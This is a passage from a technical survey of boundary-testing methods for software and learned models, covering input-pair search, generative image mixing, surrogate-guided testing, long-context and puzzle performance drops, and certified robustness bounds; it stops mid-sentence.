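AutoBVA picks starting points across the whole input range and searches around each one. One version of this local search tests the immediate neighbours. The other takes larger and larger steps in one direction until the quotient shows a change, then uses bisection to narrow the gap to two neighbouring inputs.

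The larger steps are necessary because the quotient between neighbouring inputs is often zero everywhere except at the boundary. Dobslaw and colleagues compare this to looking for a needle in a haystack, since a flat region gives no indication of which direction to search. A classifier's margin is more helpful because it usually shrinks as the input approaches the boundary.

In the byte-counting function, the search found a point where adding one byte changed the output from "1000.0 EB" to an error message, because the function had no letters for larger units. Dobslaw and colleagues report that broad sampling with simple local tests found interesting boundaries, and that the more elaborate search found others in some programs. They tested four small functions and no learned models, so their results provide little evidence about neural networks.

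### Boundary pairs for digits and simulated roads

The best-known tool of this kind for learned systems is DeepJanus. Riccio and Tonella (2020) applied it to handwritten digits and simulated driving in *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*. DeepJanus changes the shape of an input instead of its pixels. It represents a digit as a set of curves and a road as a smooth line through control points, so moving one control point gives another plausible digit or road.

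DeepJanus evolves a population of input pairs:

1. Take inputs that the system handles correctly. Copy each one and slightly alter the copy to make a pair.
2. Run the system on both members and score the pair.
3. Select the better pairs and move a control point in one member of each.
4. Store any pair in which one member passes and the other fails. If a stored pair is very similar, keep only the pair whose members are closer together.
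5. Replace some of the worst pairs with new ones, and repeat from step 2.

Two scores guide the selection. One is higher when a pair is far from the stored pairs and its two members are close together. The other measures how near the pair is to the boundary, using a number for each member that is positive for a pass and negative for a failure. For digits, this number is the classifier's confidence in the right class minus its highest confidence in any other class. For driving, it is half the lane's width minus the car's greatest distance from the lane's centre.

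DeepJanus multiplies the two members' numbers and minimises the product. If both members pass, leads of 0.8 and 0.5 score 0.40, while leads of 0.1 and 0.05 score 0.005. If one passes and the other fails, the score is −1, the best possible. If both fail, the product is positive again, so minimising it moves the search back towards the boundary.

Riccio and Tonella trained a strong and a weak version of each system. The strong digit classifier was 99.1% accurate on ordinary test images and the weak one 84.3%. They then checked how many of the failing inputs were valid.

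| Inputs | Test of validity | Strong version | Weak version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | A person reads the intended digit | 69 of 90 (77%) | 82 of 90 (91%) |
| Roads | The bends meet US design guidelines | 1 of 142 (0.7%) | 56 of 229 (24%) |

The road results support the view that a good system fails only on unreasonable inputs. The digit results fit this view less well, because people could still read 77% of the images that the strong classifier got wrong. However, they were less sure of those images than of the ones the weak classifier got wrong, with an average confidence of 0.46 compared with 1.52 on a scale from −2 to 2. Only one person judged each image.

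Riccio and Tonella also ran DLFuzz, a gradient-based tool that alters pixels directly. They measured how far each tool's misread images were from a plain printed digit. DeepJanus's images were farther away for the strong classifier (10.60) than for the weak one (10.33), while DLFuzz's distances did not differ significantly (9.89 and 9.98). DLFuzz's images looked like blurred, noisy copies of the originals. Moving control points is therefore better for finding realistic failures, and a gradient search is better for finding small pixel changes.

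### Mixing two images with a generative model

Most kinds of input lack a convenient set of control points. *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2025) introduces Mimicry, a method for image classifiers that uses a generative model instead. The model builds each image from a layered code, in which early layers mostly control shape and later ones texture and colour.

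Mimicry generates an image that the classifier recognises, notes the classifier's second choice, and generates an image of that class. It then mixes the two codes layer by layer and searches for the mixture that brings the two class probabilities closest together. If p and q are those probabilities, it minimises

|p − q| / (p + q)

The score is the difference between the two class probabilities divided by their sum, so probabilities of 0.70 and 0.20 score 0.56, and 0.48 and 0.46 score 0.02. Choosing the second most likely class as the target avoids running tests on unlikely confusions. A second objective favours mixtures that differ from earlier ones.

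Weißl and colleagues allowed up to 15,000 predictions for each boundary image and ran tests on five image collections. About 20 people per collection then marked every class they could recognise in a sample of the resulting images.

| Images | Some class is recognisable | Original class is visible | Target class is visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 96.5% | 46.0% | 42.2% |
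| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 94.4% | 41.7% | 28.0% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 86.5% | 24.0% | 32.5% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 80.3% | 47.0% | 8.9% |
| ImageNet (ten fish and bird classes) | 71.1% | 18.8% | 6.4% |

If a classifier changes its answer from 5 to 6 and people also see a 6, the classifier is right, so a recognisable image is not necessarily evidence of a fault. The clearest evidence is an image in which people still see the original class. On MNIST, such images were more common with DeepJanus (69%) than with Mimicry (46%). But Mimicry also works on photographs, which DeepJanus cannot alter because they have no curves for it to move.

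When the tester mixes codes with a single weight between 0 and 1, bisection can be applied to that weight. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026) used bisection to look for the smallest weight that changes a classifier's prediction, and rejected mixtures that differed too much from the original image. They also moved each code towards the generator's average, which makes images more typical but less varied. On MNIST, people accepted 11 of 25 boundary images without this adjustment and 20 of 25 when each code kept 60% of its distance from the average. Across the three collections and all settings, the accepted share ranged from 44% to 100%. With only 25 images per setting, small differences between settings may be due to chance.

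### Why a grid fails in five dimensions

Testing ten values for each of two numerical settings takes 100 combinations. With five settings, it takes 100,000. If results vary and each combination needs 200 runs, the total is 20 million runs, and neighbouring values are still about a tenth of the range apart. Matching the 0.001 precision of ten bisection steps would take about 10^15 combinations.

Random sampling has a similar problem. If failures occur only when every setting lies in a particular fifth of its range, they fill 4% of a two-dimensional space and 0.032% of a five-dimensional one. A thousand random tests would find about 40 failures in two dimensions, but in five dimensions they would have only a 27% chance of finding any.

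Mukai, Kato and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Balance Break?*, studied this problem in video games, where small changes to a character's strength or speed can make it win too often. Their method, BBExplorer, looks for settings at which the win rate is within 0.01 of a limit, usually 0.60:

1. From the current settings, try one step up and one step down on each setting. Five settings give ten candidates.
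2. Play a few matches with each candidate.
3. Play many more matches with the candidate whose win rate is closest to the limit.
4. Stop if its win rate is within 0.01 of the limit. Otherwise move there, shorten the step by 8% to 10%, and repeat.

A round in five dimensions takes 400 matches if each candidate plays 20 and the best one then plays another 200. Testing every candidate fully would take 2,000. The table shows the share of searches that reached the limit.

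| Game and number of settings | BBExplorer | Same search with a fixed step | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-based game, 2 | 1.000 | 0.967 | 0.200 |
| Turn-based game, 3 | 1.000 | 0.967 | 0.067 |
| Generals (strategy game), 3 | 0.550 | 0.000 | 0.006 |
| Generals, 4 | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.017 |
| Generals, 5 | 0.500 | 0.067 | 0.017 |

BBExplorer's success rate fell by about half when Mukai and colleagues switched to a strategy game, then barely changed as they added settings. The difficulty seems to come more from the game itself than from the number of settings.

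Noise also makes successful results in the strategy game less precise than they look. With 200 matches, an estimated win rate near 0.60 has a standard error of about 0.035, more than three times the tolerance of 0.01. Settings with a true win rate of 0.57 would pass the check about 20% of the time. When Mukai and colleagues replayed 15 of the successful settings, the new win rates typically differed from the original estimates by about 0.03, so the settings were near the limit but often not within 0.01 of it.

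The method finds where a verdict changes, but performance may not change steeply there. Mukai and colleagues define a cliff as a place where the win rate's slope exceeds a chosen value, and they did not measure how many cliffs they found. A tester can check whether a boundary point is a cliff by making a small change on each side of it and comparing the win rates. The experiments covered two games, and none of the systems under test was a learned model.

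### Choosing tests with a surrogate model

BBExplorer uses only its latest round of results to choose the next candidates. A surrogate model uses all of them. It is a cheap approximation of the system, such as a random forest or a Gaussian process (a smooth curve fit that also estimates its own uncertainty). The tester proceeds as follows:

1. Run the system on a few dozen inputs spread across the operating range.
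2. Fit the surrogate to the results.
3. Use it to predict the outcome for thousands of untested inputs.
4. Run the system on the input whose predicted result is closest to the pass/fail line.
5. Add the result, refit the surrogate, and repeat until the budget runs out.

A numerical result, such as a car's clearance from an obstacle, is more helpful than a pass or fail because it shows how far a scenario is from the boundary between the two. But the scenario predicted to be closest to that boundary isn't always the most useful one to test. Suppose a surrogate model predicts the clearance for three scenarios, where a clearance below zero means a collision.

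| Scenario | Predicted clearance | Standard error | Chance that the predicted verdict is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 m | 0.1 m | 2.3% |
| B | 1.0 m | 1.0 m | 16% |
| C | −0.5 m | 0.1 m | Below 0.0001% |

Scenario A is closest to the line, but testing B is more likely to show that the surrogate put the scenario on the wrong side of it. A search can account for both distance and uncertainty by dividing each input's distance from the line by its standard error and testing the input with the smallest result.

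Many surrogates assume that nearby inputs have similar results, and a cliff breaks that assumption. A smooth curve fitted to results on both sides of a jump will slope gently between them, and its error estimates may be too small there. A search that uses a surrogate also tends to refine the boundary it has already found. Using perhaps a fifth of the runs on random inputs gives it a chance to find another. Mukai and colleagues left surrogates out of their comparison because building one would have required further modelling choices, so their results don't show whether surrogates are better than the methods they tested.

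### Searching over text edits

Language models take words instead of continuous numbers, so a search has to choose from a list of permitted edits. Suppose a model sorts customer messages into refunds, deliveries and complaints. If a message has 20 words and each word has five acceptable substitutes, there are 100 versions with one substitution, 4,750 with two and 142,500 with three.

A greedy search tests all 100 single substitutions, keeps the one that lowers the margin most, and then looks for the best second substitution among the other 19 words. Three rounds take 100 + 95 + 90 = 285 runs. The search can miss two substitutions that together flip the category if neither lowers the margin much alone. Keeping the best five versions after each round, instead of one, reduces that risk but takes roughly five times as many runs in the later rounds.

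If the system returns no probabilities, the vote gap from repeated runs can replace the margin. Greedy search works poorly when each edit gives only a yes-or-no result, because most edits leave the category unchanged and so provide no basis for choosing which to keep.

### Items that a language model passes half the time

Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, search for whole tasks at the limit of a model's ability rather than edits to a given task. Their method, Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, looks for tasks that a model passes about half the time when its answers vary at random, because tasks it always passes or always fails give little information about where its limit lies.

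Each item combines a plain request with up to three additions that make it harder. In the instruction-following category, the request might be to write a short product description, with a word limit and a required format as additions. In the sycophancy category, which measures whether a model gives up a correct answer under pressure, the request is a factual question and an addition might be a persuasive but mistaken objection. The instruction-following category has 823 requests and 83 additions, which makes about 76 million combinations of one request and three additions.

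The search estimates the pass rate p for a combination by running it repeatedly, and gives it a reward of

r = 1 − 2|p − 0.5|

An item that is passed in 18 of 40 runs gets a reward of 0.9, while one passed in 36 gets 0.2. The search favours requests and additions that have led to high rewards before. It uses more additions if items are too easy and fewer if they are too hard.

To compare models, Wang and colleagues place each model's ability θ and each item's difficulty β on one scale, using a formula from educational testing:

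probability of a pass = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − β)))

A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty passes that item half the time, and a model whose ability is 2 units above it passes 88% of the time. The scale comes from running each item 40 times on each of nine open-weight models with 4 to 72 billion parameters.

Stronger models received harder items, with a rank correlation of 0.97 in both the instruction-following and sycophancy categories. The scale was much less accurate for individual items. In these two categories, its predicted pass rates typically differed from the observed ones by 16 to 29 percentage points, whereas sampling error from 40 runs would account for only about 8 points. An item at one model's limit may therefore be easy or hard for another model of similar overall ability, so a tester should repeat the search for each new model.

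The scale can also misplace a model that is stronger than the original nine. Phi-4-reasoning-plus had an estimated sycophancy resistance of 1.78 from a short adaptive test and 3.13 from the full set of items. Adding 50 new boundary items narrowed the gap, with estimates of 2.35 and 2.96. Another language model writes and judges the sycophancy items, so its biases can affect where the limit appears to be.

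An item with a 50% pass rate is a good place to look for a sudden performance drop, but that rate alone does not show that a small change has a large effect. To check, a tester can remove one addition at a time and repeat the 40 runs. If removing the word limit raises the pass rate from 50% to 95%, that constraint accounts for most of the failures. If every removal raises it by only a few points, the item is simply difficult.

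### How searches go wrong

A search that selects for failures also selects for faulty test inputs, such as those whose meaning has changed. Suppose 4 of 100 word substitutions change a message's meaning, and 3 of those 4 flip its predicted category, as do 2 of the other 96. The faulty substitutions are only 4% of the total but cause 60% of the flips. As in a paired test, the tester should check whether the substitution behind each reported flip preserved the message's meaning.

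A search can also return hundreds of near-copies of one failure. In date-handling software, changing 28 February to 29 February causes an error in both 2021 and 2022, but both pairs of dates reveal the same boundary. AutoBVA groups its results by whether the outputs are normal or errors, then by how similar they are, and shows the tester one example from each group. DeepJanus avoids storing near-copies. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes quality-diversity search, which keeps the best example of each kind of behaviour instead of the best examples overall. Even after removing near-copies, the tester can't treat the share of failures in a search as the system's failure rate.

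In simulated tests, the simulator may cause the failure, rather than the system being tested. If a car travels at 30 metres per second and the simulator checks for collisions every 0.05 seconds, the car moves 1.5 metres between checks and may pass through a narrow post. Checking every 0.01 seconds cuts that distance to 0.3 metres. The tester should rerun important boundary cases with a shorter time step, and in a second simulator if one is available, to see whether the boundary moves.

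Random variation can also look like a boundary. With a noise floor of 3%, a search that tries 1,000 edits once each will produce about 30 apparent flips even if none of the edits has any effect. The tester should rerun both inputs in every reported pair at least ten times each, with new random seeds, and judge the pair only on the new runs. The original results are biased because the search selected them for showing a difference.

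## Testing along a scale of length, complexity or noise

A system's average performance can fall sharply as one property of its input grows, such as the length of a document, the number of steps in a puzzle or the amount of noise in an image. To find such a fall, a tester measures performance at several points on a scale:

1. Choose a quantity that the test can set exactly, such as the number of tokens.
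2. Hold everything else fixed. For length, put the same question and evidence inside more and more irrelevant text. For image noise, draw one noise pattern per image and multiply it by each level.
3. Measure a few widely spaced points across the whole operating range.
4. Add points where performance changes most between neighbours.
5. Fit a smooth curve and a change-point model, which has one level before the change and another after it.
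6. Compare their predictions at points left out of the fitting.

If each point on the scale is tested with a different set of 100 questions, the difference in accuracy between two points has a standard error of up to 7 percentage points. Using the same questions at every point usually reduces this error, because differences in question difficulty cancel out.

### Smooth curve or step?

A suitable smooth curve is

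accuracy(x) = low + (high − low) / (1 + exp((x − c) / w))

Here c is the midpoint of the fall and w sets its width. The curve takes about 4.4w to go from 10% to 90% of the way down. As w approaches zero, the curve becomes the change-point model.

Suppose a tester uses 400 questions at each length and fits a high level of 90%, a low level of 50%, a midpoint of 48,000 tokens and a width of 4,000 tokens. The table compares the two models at four lengths that the tester left out of the fit.

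| Length in tokens | Measured accuracy | Smooth curve | Change-point model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36,000 | 87% | 88% | 90% |
| 44,000 | 81% | 79% | 90% |
| 52,000 | 62% | 61% | 50% |
| 60,000 | 51% | 52% | 50% |

The smooth curve is typically off by 1.3 percentage points and the change-point model by 7.7, while sampling error is only about 2. The fall is therefore steep but spread over roughly 18,000 tokens. At 32,000 and 64,000 tokens, the two models' predictions differ by less than one point, so a tester who measured only at those lengths could not tell which one fits better.

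The held-back points also guard against false cliffs. Fitting a change-point model means searching for the split that best separates high results from low ones, and random variation will produce such a split even if true accuracy is constant. The comparison should include a straight line too, since a steady decline is the simplest alternative to a cliff.

### The scale can create the shape

Testers often double the input length at each step, which can make a steady decline look like a sudden drop. If accuracy falls by 0.1 percentage points per 1,000 tokens, it drops by 0.8 points between 8,000 and 16,000 tokens and by 12.8 points between 128,000 and 256,000. Plotting the results against both the length and its logarithm shows whether the apparent sudden drop depends on the choice of axis.

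Severity levels in image tests can also be unevenly spaced. ImageNet-C, a set of artificially degraded photographs that Hendrycks and Dietterich released in 2019, has five severity levels for each of 15 kinds of damage. For Gaussian noise, the levels have standard deviations of 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26 and 0.38, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. The last step adds three times as much noise as the first, so if accuracy fell at a constant rate per unit of noise, a plot against level number would look three times as steep there. Testers should plot accuracy against the standard deviation instead, and test intermediate values before concluding that a drop is sudden.

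### A reported cliff in long documents

Wang, Min and Zou (2026), in *Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs*, report a sharp fall for Qwen2.5-7B, a model with a maximum context of 131,072 tokens. They scored its answers with F1, which measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer. Precision is the share of the model's words that are in the reference, recall is the share of the reference's words that the model gave, and

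F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the reference is "the old lighthouse keeper" and the model answers "the keeper", precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67.

The average F1 was 0.556 at 40% of the maximum context and 0.302 at 50%, and it stayed low at greater lengths. Wang and colleagues put the threshold at 43.2%, or about 56,000 tokens. This is the median estimate from five detection methods, which ranged from 41.8% to 45.0%. They advise users to stay below 40%.

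The study kept every text at its natural length, because cutting a text can remove evidence and padding it can distract the model. As a result, each length has different questions. The short texts were encyclopaedia passages from SQuAD, and the long ones were whole stories from NarrativeQA. The switch between the two can't by itself explain the fall, since the SQuAD texts end at 10% of the maximum. However, NarrativeQA contains both film scripts and books, and books tend to be longer, so the kind of text may also change along the scale. Testing the same questions on texts padded to several lengths would help separate the effect of length from the effects of different questions and kinds of text.

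The agreement between the five methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because all five used the same data and four used the same filter, which restricted the performance peak to between 30% and 60% of the maximum. Redrawing the questions at random and repeating the whole analysis would give a better estimate of the uncertainty. The scores reported below the 40% mark are presumably averages, since they range only from 0.51 to 0.60, too narrow a range for individual answers. A significance test on averages can greatly exaggerate how consistent the difference is.

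Wang and colleagues also claim that theory predicts a threshold near 49% of the maximum. The model encodes a token's position as a rotation, and they calculate that the rotation repeats after 62,832 tokens, just under half the maximum. But their formula multiplies this figure by 0.4 to 0.5, which would put the threshold at 19% to 24%. They attribute the gap between 49% and the measured 43.2% to other limits, whose values they inferred from that measurement. The threshold is therefore a measurement on one model and one task that the theory did not successfully predict.

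### Gradual and abrupt declines in 26 models

*ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models at eight lengths, doubling from 8K to 1M tokens. Seven kinds of task varied in length, mostly with 100 items per task at each length. Most models' scores fell fairly steadily with each doubling up to 128K, then diverged. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash lost only 5 to 15 points between 128K and 1M. Between 128K and 256K, Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 66.4 to 54.4, and GLM-4.7, running without reasoning, fell from 30.1 to 7.0.

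Some of these drops may have occurred because the test software removed the middle of any input that exceeded a model's advertised context limit. A model with a limit of 200,000 tokens would lose more than a fifth of a 256K input, possibly including the evidence. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that results past 128K reflect both this truncation and real weakness. Testing just below and just above the limit, as described earlier, can separate the two.

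The doubling grid also locates a drop only roughly. A drop between 128K and 256K could be a sudden fall at one length or a gradual decline across 128,000 tokens. If there is a single sudden fall, three rounds of bisection would narrow the interval to 16,000 tokens.

The benchmark's overall score can't show where performance drops either, because it averages performance over length. A model that starts high and collapses can get the same score as one that is mediocre throughout. The average also gives wider intervals more weight, so the results at 256K, 512K and 1M make up about 82% of each task's score for the full range.

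### Does the location carry over?

A threshold measured on one model does not predict another model's threshold well. When Huang and colleagues extended the range from 128K to 1M, the overall score fell by 8.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 and by 60.5% for GLM-4.7. GPT-5.2 dropped from fourth place to eighth.

A model's performance drop on one task also doesn't reliably predict its drop on another. GPT-5.2's score for learning a classification from examples in the prompt stayed at 98, while its score for retrieving items from a long text fell from 88 to 47. GLM-5's question-answering score fell by 81%, but its score for learning from examples did not fall. Coding scores fell less than most.

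The ranking of models carries over much better than the lengths at which their performance drops. The ranking at 128K alone had a correlation of 0.977 with the ranking across all eight lengths. Someone choosing between models could therefore start by testing only at 128K, but would still have to test the chosen model on the actual task at every length they plan to use. Reasoning models usually declined less, with 11 of 15 losing under 25%, but reasoning may not be the cause. Developers have since released newer models, and the 26 in the benchmark vary too much to be a good guide to where the newer ones will drop.

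### The dispute over puzzles

A tester can make a puzzle more complex without changing its rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles its length.

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported that reasoning models failed abruptly on puzzles beyond a certain complexity. The models often wrote less reasoning near that point, even though they had tokens left.

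Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that the test design caused much of the collapse. The reply argued that the full list of moves could exceed the output limit. If each move takes ten tokens, a 13-disk solution needs about 82,000 tokens, so a model with a limit of 64,000 cannot write it out. It also argued that some of the river-crossing puzzles, in which the model must ferry pairs across a river under safety rules, had no solution. The crossing is impossible for six or more pairs in a boat that holds three.

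Both objections are valid for the puzzles they cover, and a tester should remove those puzzles before fitting a curve. But the objections don't explain failures on solvable puzzles with short solutions. A ten-disk solution takes only about 10,000 tokens, although any reasoning before it also counts toward the limit. Lawsen also reported that models could write a program that solves the 15-disk puzzle. But the program is a textbook exercise, so a model may have memorized it and still make mistakes when carrying out the moves.

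In April 2026, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues published a larger controlled study, *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, which tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles. A program checked every solution. They report that accuracy was high on simple puzzles but fell rapidly, often by more than 50%, once complexity passed a threshold that differed between puzzles. Longer reasoning did not reliably help.

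Two features of such tests need care:

- **Solvability.** Jugs that hold 4 and 6 litres can never measure out 3 litres. In random logic puzzles with three terms per clause, the share that have a solution drops steeply near 4.26 clauses per variable. A tester who counts only solutions as passes would see a cliff there even with a perfect solver, unless an exact solver first removes the impossible cases.
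- **The checker's rules.** In one of the nine puzzles, a piece may jump only over an opposing piece. The published checking procedure requires only that some piece is there, so it could accept an illegal solution.

Utsho and colleagues define the collapse threshold as the complexity at which accuracy falls fastest. A gradual decline also has such a point, so a threshold under this definition is not evidence of a sudden drop. The tester should report the range of complexity over which accuracy falls, along with the midpoint of the fall.

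### When the metric makes the cliff

Utsho and colleagues expected a model that really follows an algorithm to decline gradually, and one that relies on pattern matching to fail abruptly. Their own formula shows why that inference is unsafe. If every one of L steps must be right, and each is right with independent probability p, the chance of complete success is

p^L

In a task with 100 steps, raising the probability p that each step succeeds from 0.99 to 0.999 raises the task's success rate from 37% to 90%, so a small improvement in each step looks like a large jump in ability. Adding steps while p stays constant looks like a large drop in ability, as in the Tower of Hanoi.

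| Disks | Moves | Success if each move is 99% reliable | Success if each move is 99.9% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 86% | 99% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% | 94% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | Practically 0 | 2% |

In both columns, the model follows the right method throughout and makes mistakes at a constant rate. The collapse occurs because the list must contain no mistakes and each added disk doubles the work.

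A tester can check whether longer tasks make each step less reliable by converting each success rate into an error rate per step, −ln(success) / L, where L is the number of steps. If a model solves the Tower of Hanoi 77% of the time with eight disks (255 moves) and 36% of the time with ten (1,023 moves), the error rate is about 0.1% per move in both cases, so the model has not become less reliable. If success at ten disks were 5%, the error rate would be 0.29%, nearly three times as high, which would mean that each move was less reliable in the longer puzzle. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects them. Recording the position of the first wrong move in each solution is a more direct test.

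All-or-nothing scoring can exaggerate declines with length as well. The question-answering task in ATLAS gives no credit unless the model lists all the relevant documents, up to a set number. If a question has three such documents and the chance of finding each falls from 0.9 to 0.7, the score falls from 73% to 34%. This may partly explain why question answering had one of the steepest declines.

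A sudden drop that comes from the metric can still matter in practice. If one wrong step ruins a payment run, the chance of every step being correct is the right measure, and the tester should report it together with the error rate per step.

### The Fano-style bound

*A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) presents a theory of where accuracy must fall on questions whose answer depends on a chain of facts. An example is a question about the birth date of the lead actor in a film by a certain director. Each link in the chain is called a hop.

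The theory compares two quantities, both measured in bits. The information demand β is the uncertainty about the right answer, given the question and the context. Picking one of eight equally likely answers takes 3 bits. The capacity C is the entropy of the model's output, which limits how much information one pass can convey. If N is the number of possible answers and a is the accuracy, the derivation runs as follows:

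1. The output supplies at most C bits about the answer, so at least β − C bits of uncertainty remain.
2. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, says that the remaining uncertainty is at most h(a) + (1 − a) log₂(N − 1). Here h(a) = −a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂(1 − a), which never exceeds 1.
3. Together, these give h(a) + (1 − a) log₂(N − 1) ≥ β − C.
4. If all answers are equally likely, β = log₂ N. Replacing h(a) with 1 and log₂(N − 1) with β can only loosen the limit, and gives 1 + (1 − a)β ≥ β − C.

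Rearranging the last line gives

a ≤ (C + 1) / β

with a maximum of 1. Wan and colleagues call the point where β exceeds C + 1 the "accuracy cliff". With C = 200, the limit is 100% at β = 201, 91% at β = 221 and 50% at β = 402. The curve bends abruptly at the threshold but then declines slowly, so even a model that always reached the limit would not show a sudden large drop.

### Estimating the bound's quantities

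Neither β nor C comes from a direct measurement. For a question with h hops and a context of L tokens, Wan and colleagues assume that

β = β₀ + αLγ^(h−1)

They then fit β₀, α, γ and C to 24 average F1 scores, one for each combination of four hop counts and six lengths, separately for each prompting method. Multiplying β₀, α and C + 1 by the same number leaves every prediction unchanged, so the data can't determine the capacity itself.

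The values Wan and colleagues searched are also hard to interpret as bits. The search for C ran from 20 to 400, but even 10,000 candidate answers in a text would create only about 13 bits of uncertainty. The context in these experiments also determines the answer, so strictly speaking, β is zero and the theorem sets no limit. They treat similar but irrelevant statements as a source of uncertainty, but this describes how hard the task is for the model rather than the entropy in the theorem.

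Wan and colleagues report a low average error for the fitted curves. The table shows some of the F1 scores used to fit them, for Qwen3-14B prompted to reason step by step.

| Hops | 500 tokens | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.09 |

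The theory correctly predicts that scores fall earlier when a question has more hops, but the shape of its curve fits less well. For four hops, a curve of the assumed form that passes through the scores at 2,000 and 4,000 tokens gives 0.28 at 8,000 tokens and 0.23 at 10,000, while the measured scores were 0.17 and 0.09.

By design, four-hop questions also came with 2.8 times as many misleading statements as one-hop questions. When Wan and colleagues removed the misleading statements, hops added almost nothing to the fitted demand, so the statements may matter more than the length of the chain.

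Splitting a question into single hops and asking them one at a time raised the four-hop score at 8,000 tokens from 0.17 to 0.69. The result does little to support this theory in particular, because smaller questions should be easier under most theories.

### Why an upper bound does not locate the fall

Below the threshold, the upper bound on accuracy is 100%, which rules nothing out, so a model can fail well below the threshold. When the prompt asked for the answer directly, Qwen3-14B scored only 0.78 on two-hop questions at 500 tokens, the shortest length tested. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that models generally do not reach the bound in practice.

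The fitted curve is not a true upper bound either. The fitting procedure minimises the average distance to the measured scores, whether they lie above or below the curve, so some scores can exceed it. The curve is better understood as a summary of the measurements that may help estimate scores at lengths between those tested.

A tester could check whether it can forecast anything further by fitting it to scores on one-, two- and three-hop questions, keeping the number of misleading statements constant, and predicting the four-hop scores before measuring them. The forecast should be more accurate than one from a simple alternative, such as a logistic curve fitted to the same scores.

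## Proving that a region contains no flip

A search can miss a flip, but a certificate proves that no change within a stated set alters the model's output for a given input. The proof applies only to that input, that set of changes and that exact model. If a tester certifies one photograph against changes of one shade per pixel, a flip could still occur in another photograph, after a small rotation, or after further training of the network.

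A model's output can be provably stable and still wrong, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which they can prove there is no flip.

Most methods compute a lower bound on the margin over the whole region. If the bound is above zero, the region contains no flip. If it is below zero, the region may contain a flip, or the bound may be too loose to rule one out.

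### Bounding a small network by hand

Interval bound propagation is the simplest method. It replaces each input number with the range of values it may take and carries the ranges through the network. To find the lowest value of a weighted sum, it uses the low end of every input with a positive weight and the high end of every input with a negative weight. Many networks then apply a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so the method applies the ReLU to both ends of the range.

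Suppose a network with two neurons checks whether two sensor readings, x1 and x2, agree:

h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)

h2 = max(0, x2 − x1)

margin = 1 − h1 − h2

The network outputs agreement when the margin is positive. If both readings are 0.5, the margin is 1. The table shows what happens when each reading may change by up to e.

| e | Range of x1 − x2 | Range of h1 and of h2 | Interval bound on the margin | True lowest margin |
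|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.4 to 0.4 | 0 to 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | −0.6 to 0.6 | 0 to 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | −1.2 to 1.2 | 0 to 1.2 | −1.4 | −0.2 |

For e = 0.2, the bound proves that there is no flip. For e = 0.3, it is too loose to show whether there is one, because it allows both neurons to reach 0.6 together, although only one can be positive at a time. For e = 0.6, there is a real flip, at readings of 1.1 and −0.1. The bound is negative for both e = 0.3 and e = 0.6, so a negative bound alone doesn't show whether a flip exists.

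Better tools keep track of how each neuron depends on the input. If a neuron's input z ranges from l (below zero) to u (above zero), a straight line lies on or above the ReLU over that range:

max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

With e = 0.3 and z = x1 − x2, this gives h1 ≤ 0.5z + 0.3 and h2 ≤ −0.5z + 0.3. Adding these cancels z, so h1 + h2 is at most 0.6 and the margin is at least 0.4, which is its true minimum. In a deep network, the gaps between the lines and the true values usually accumulate from layer to layer, so this bound can also be too loose to show whether the region contains a flip.

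### Exact methods and their worst case

Exact methods split the problem into cases. In the sensor network with e = 0.3, if x1 is at least x2, then h2 is zero and h1 is at most 0.6; otherwise, h1 is zero and h2 is at most 0.6. The margin is at least 0.4 in both cases, so the region contains no flip.

Branch and bound automates this. It computes a bound for the region. If the bound doesn't rule out a flip, the method splits the region, either by whether one neuron is on or off or by cutting an input range in two. It discards each part whose bound is above zero and stops when no parts remain or when it finds a flip.

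A tester can instead give the whole problem to a constraint solver. Each neuron gets a variable a that must be 0 or 1, along with four conditions:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u × a, h ≤ z − l × (1 − a)

If a is 1, these constraints force h to equal z, and if a is 0, they force h to be zero. The solver then searches the region for an input whose margin is zero or less.

Both methods always reach an answer given enough time, but n neurons that could each be on or off create up to 2^n cases, or about 10^90 for 300 neurons. Small regions are easier because most neurons stay either on or off throughout the region and need no split.

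Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether a region of a ReLU network contains a violation, such as a flip, is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves every problem of this kind without the time growing exponentially in the worst case. The proof turns logic puzzles with three terms per clause into networks. One way to do this is as follows:

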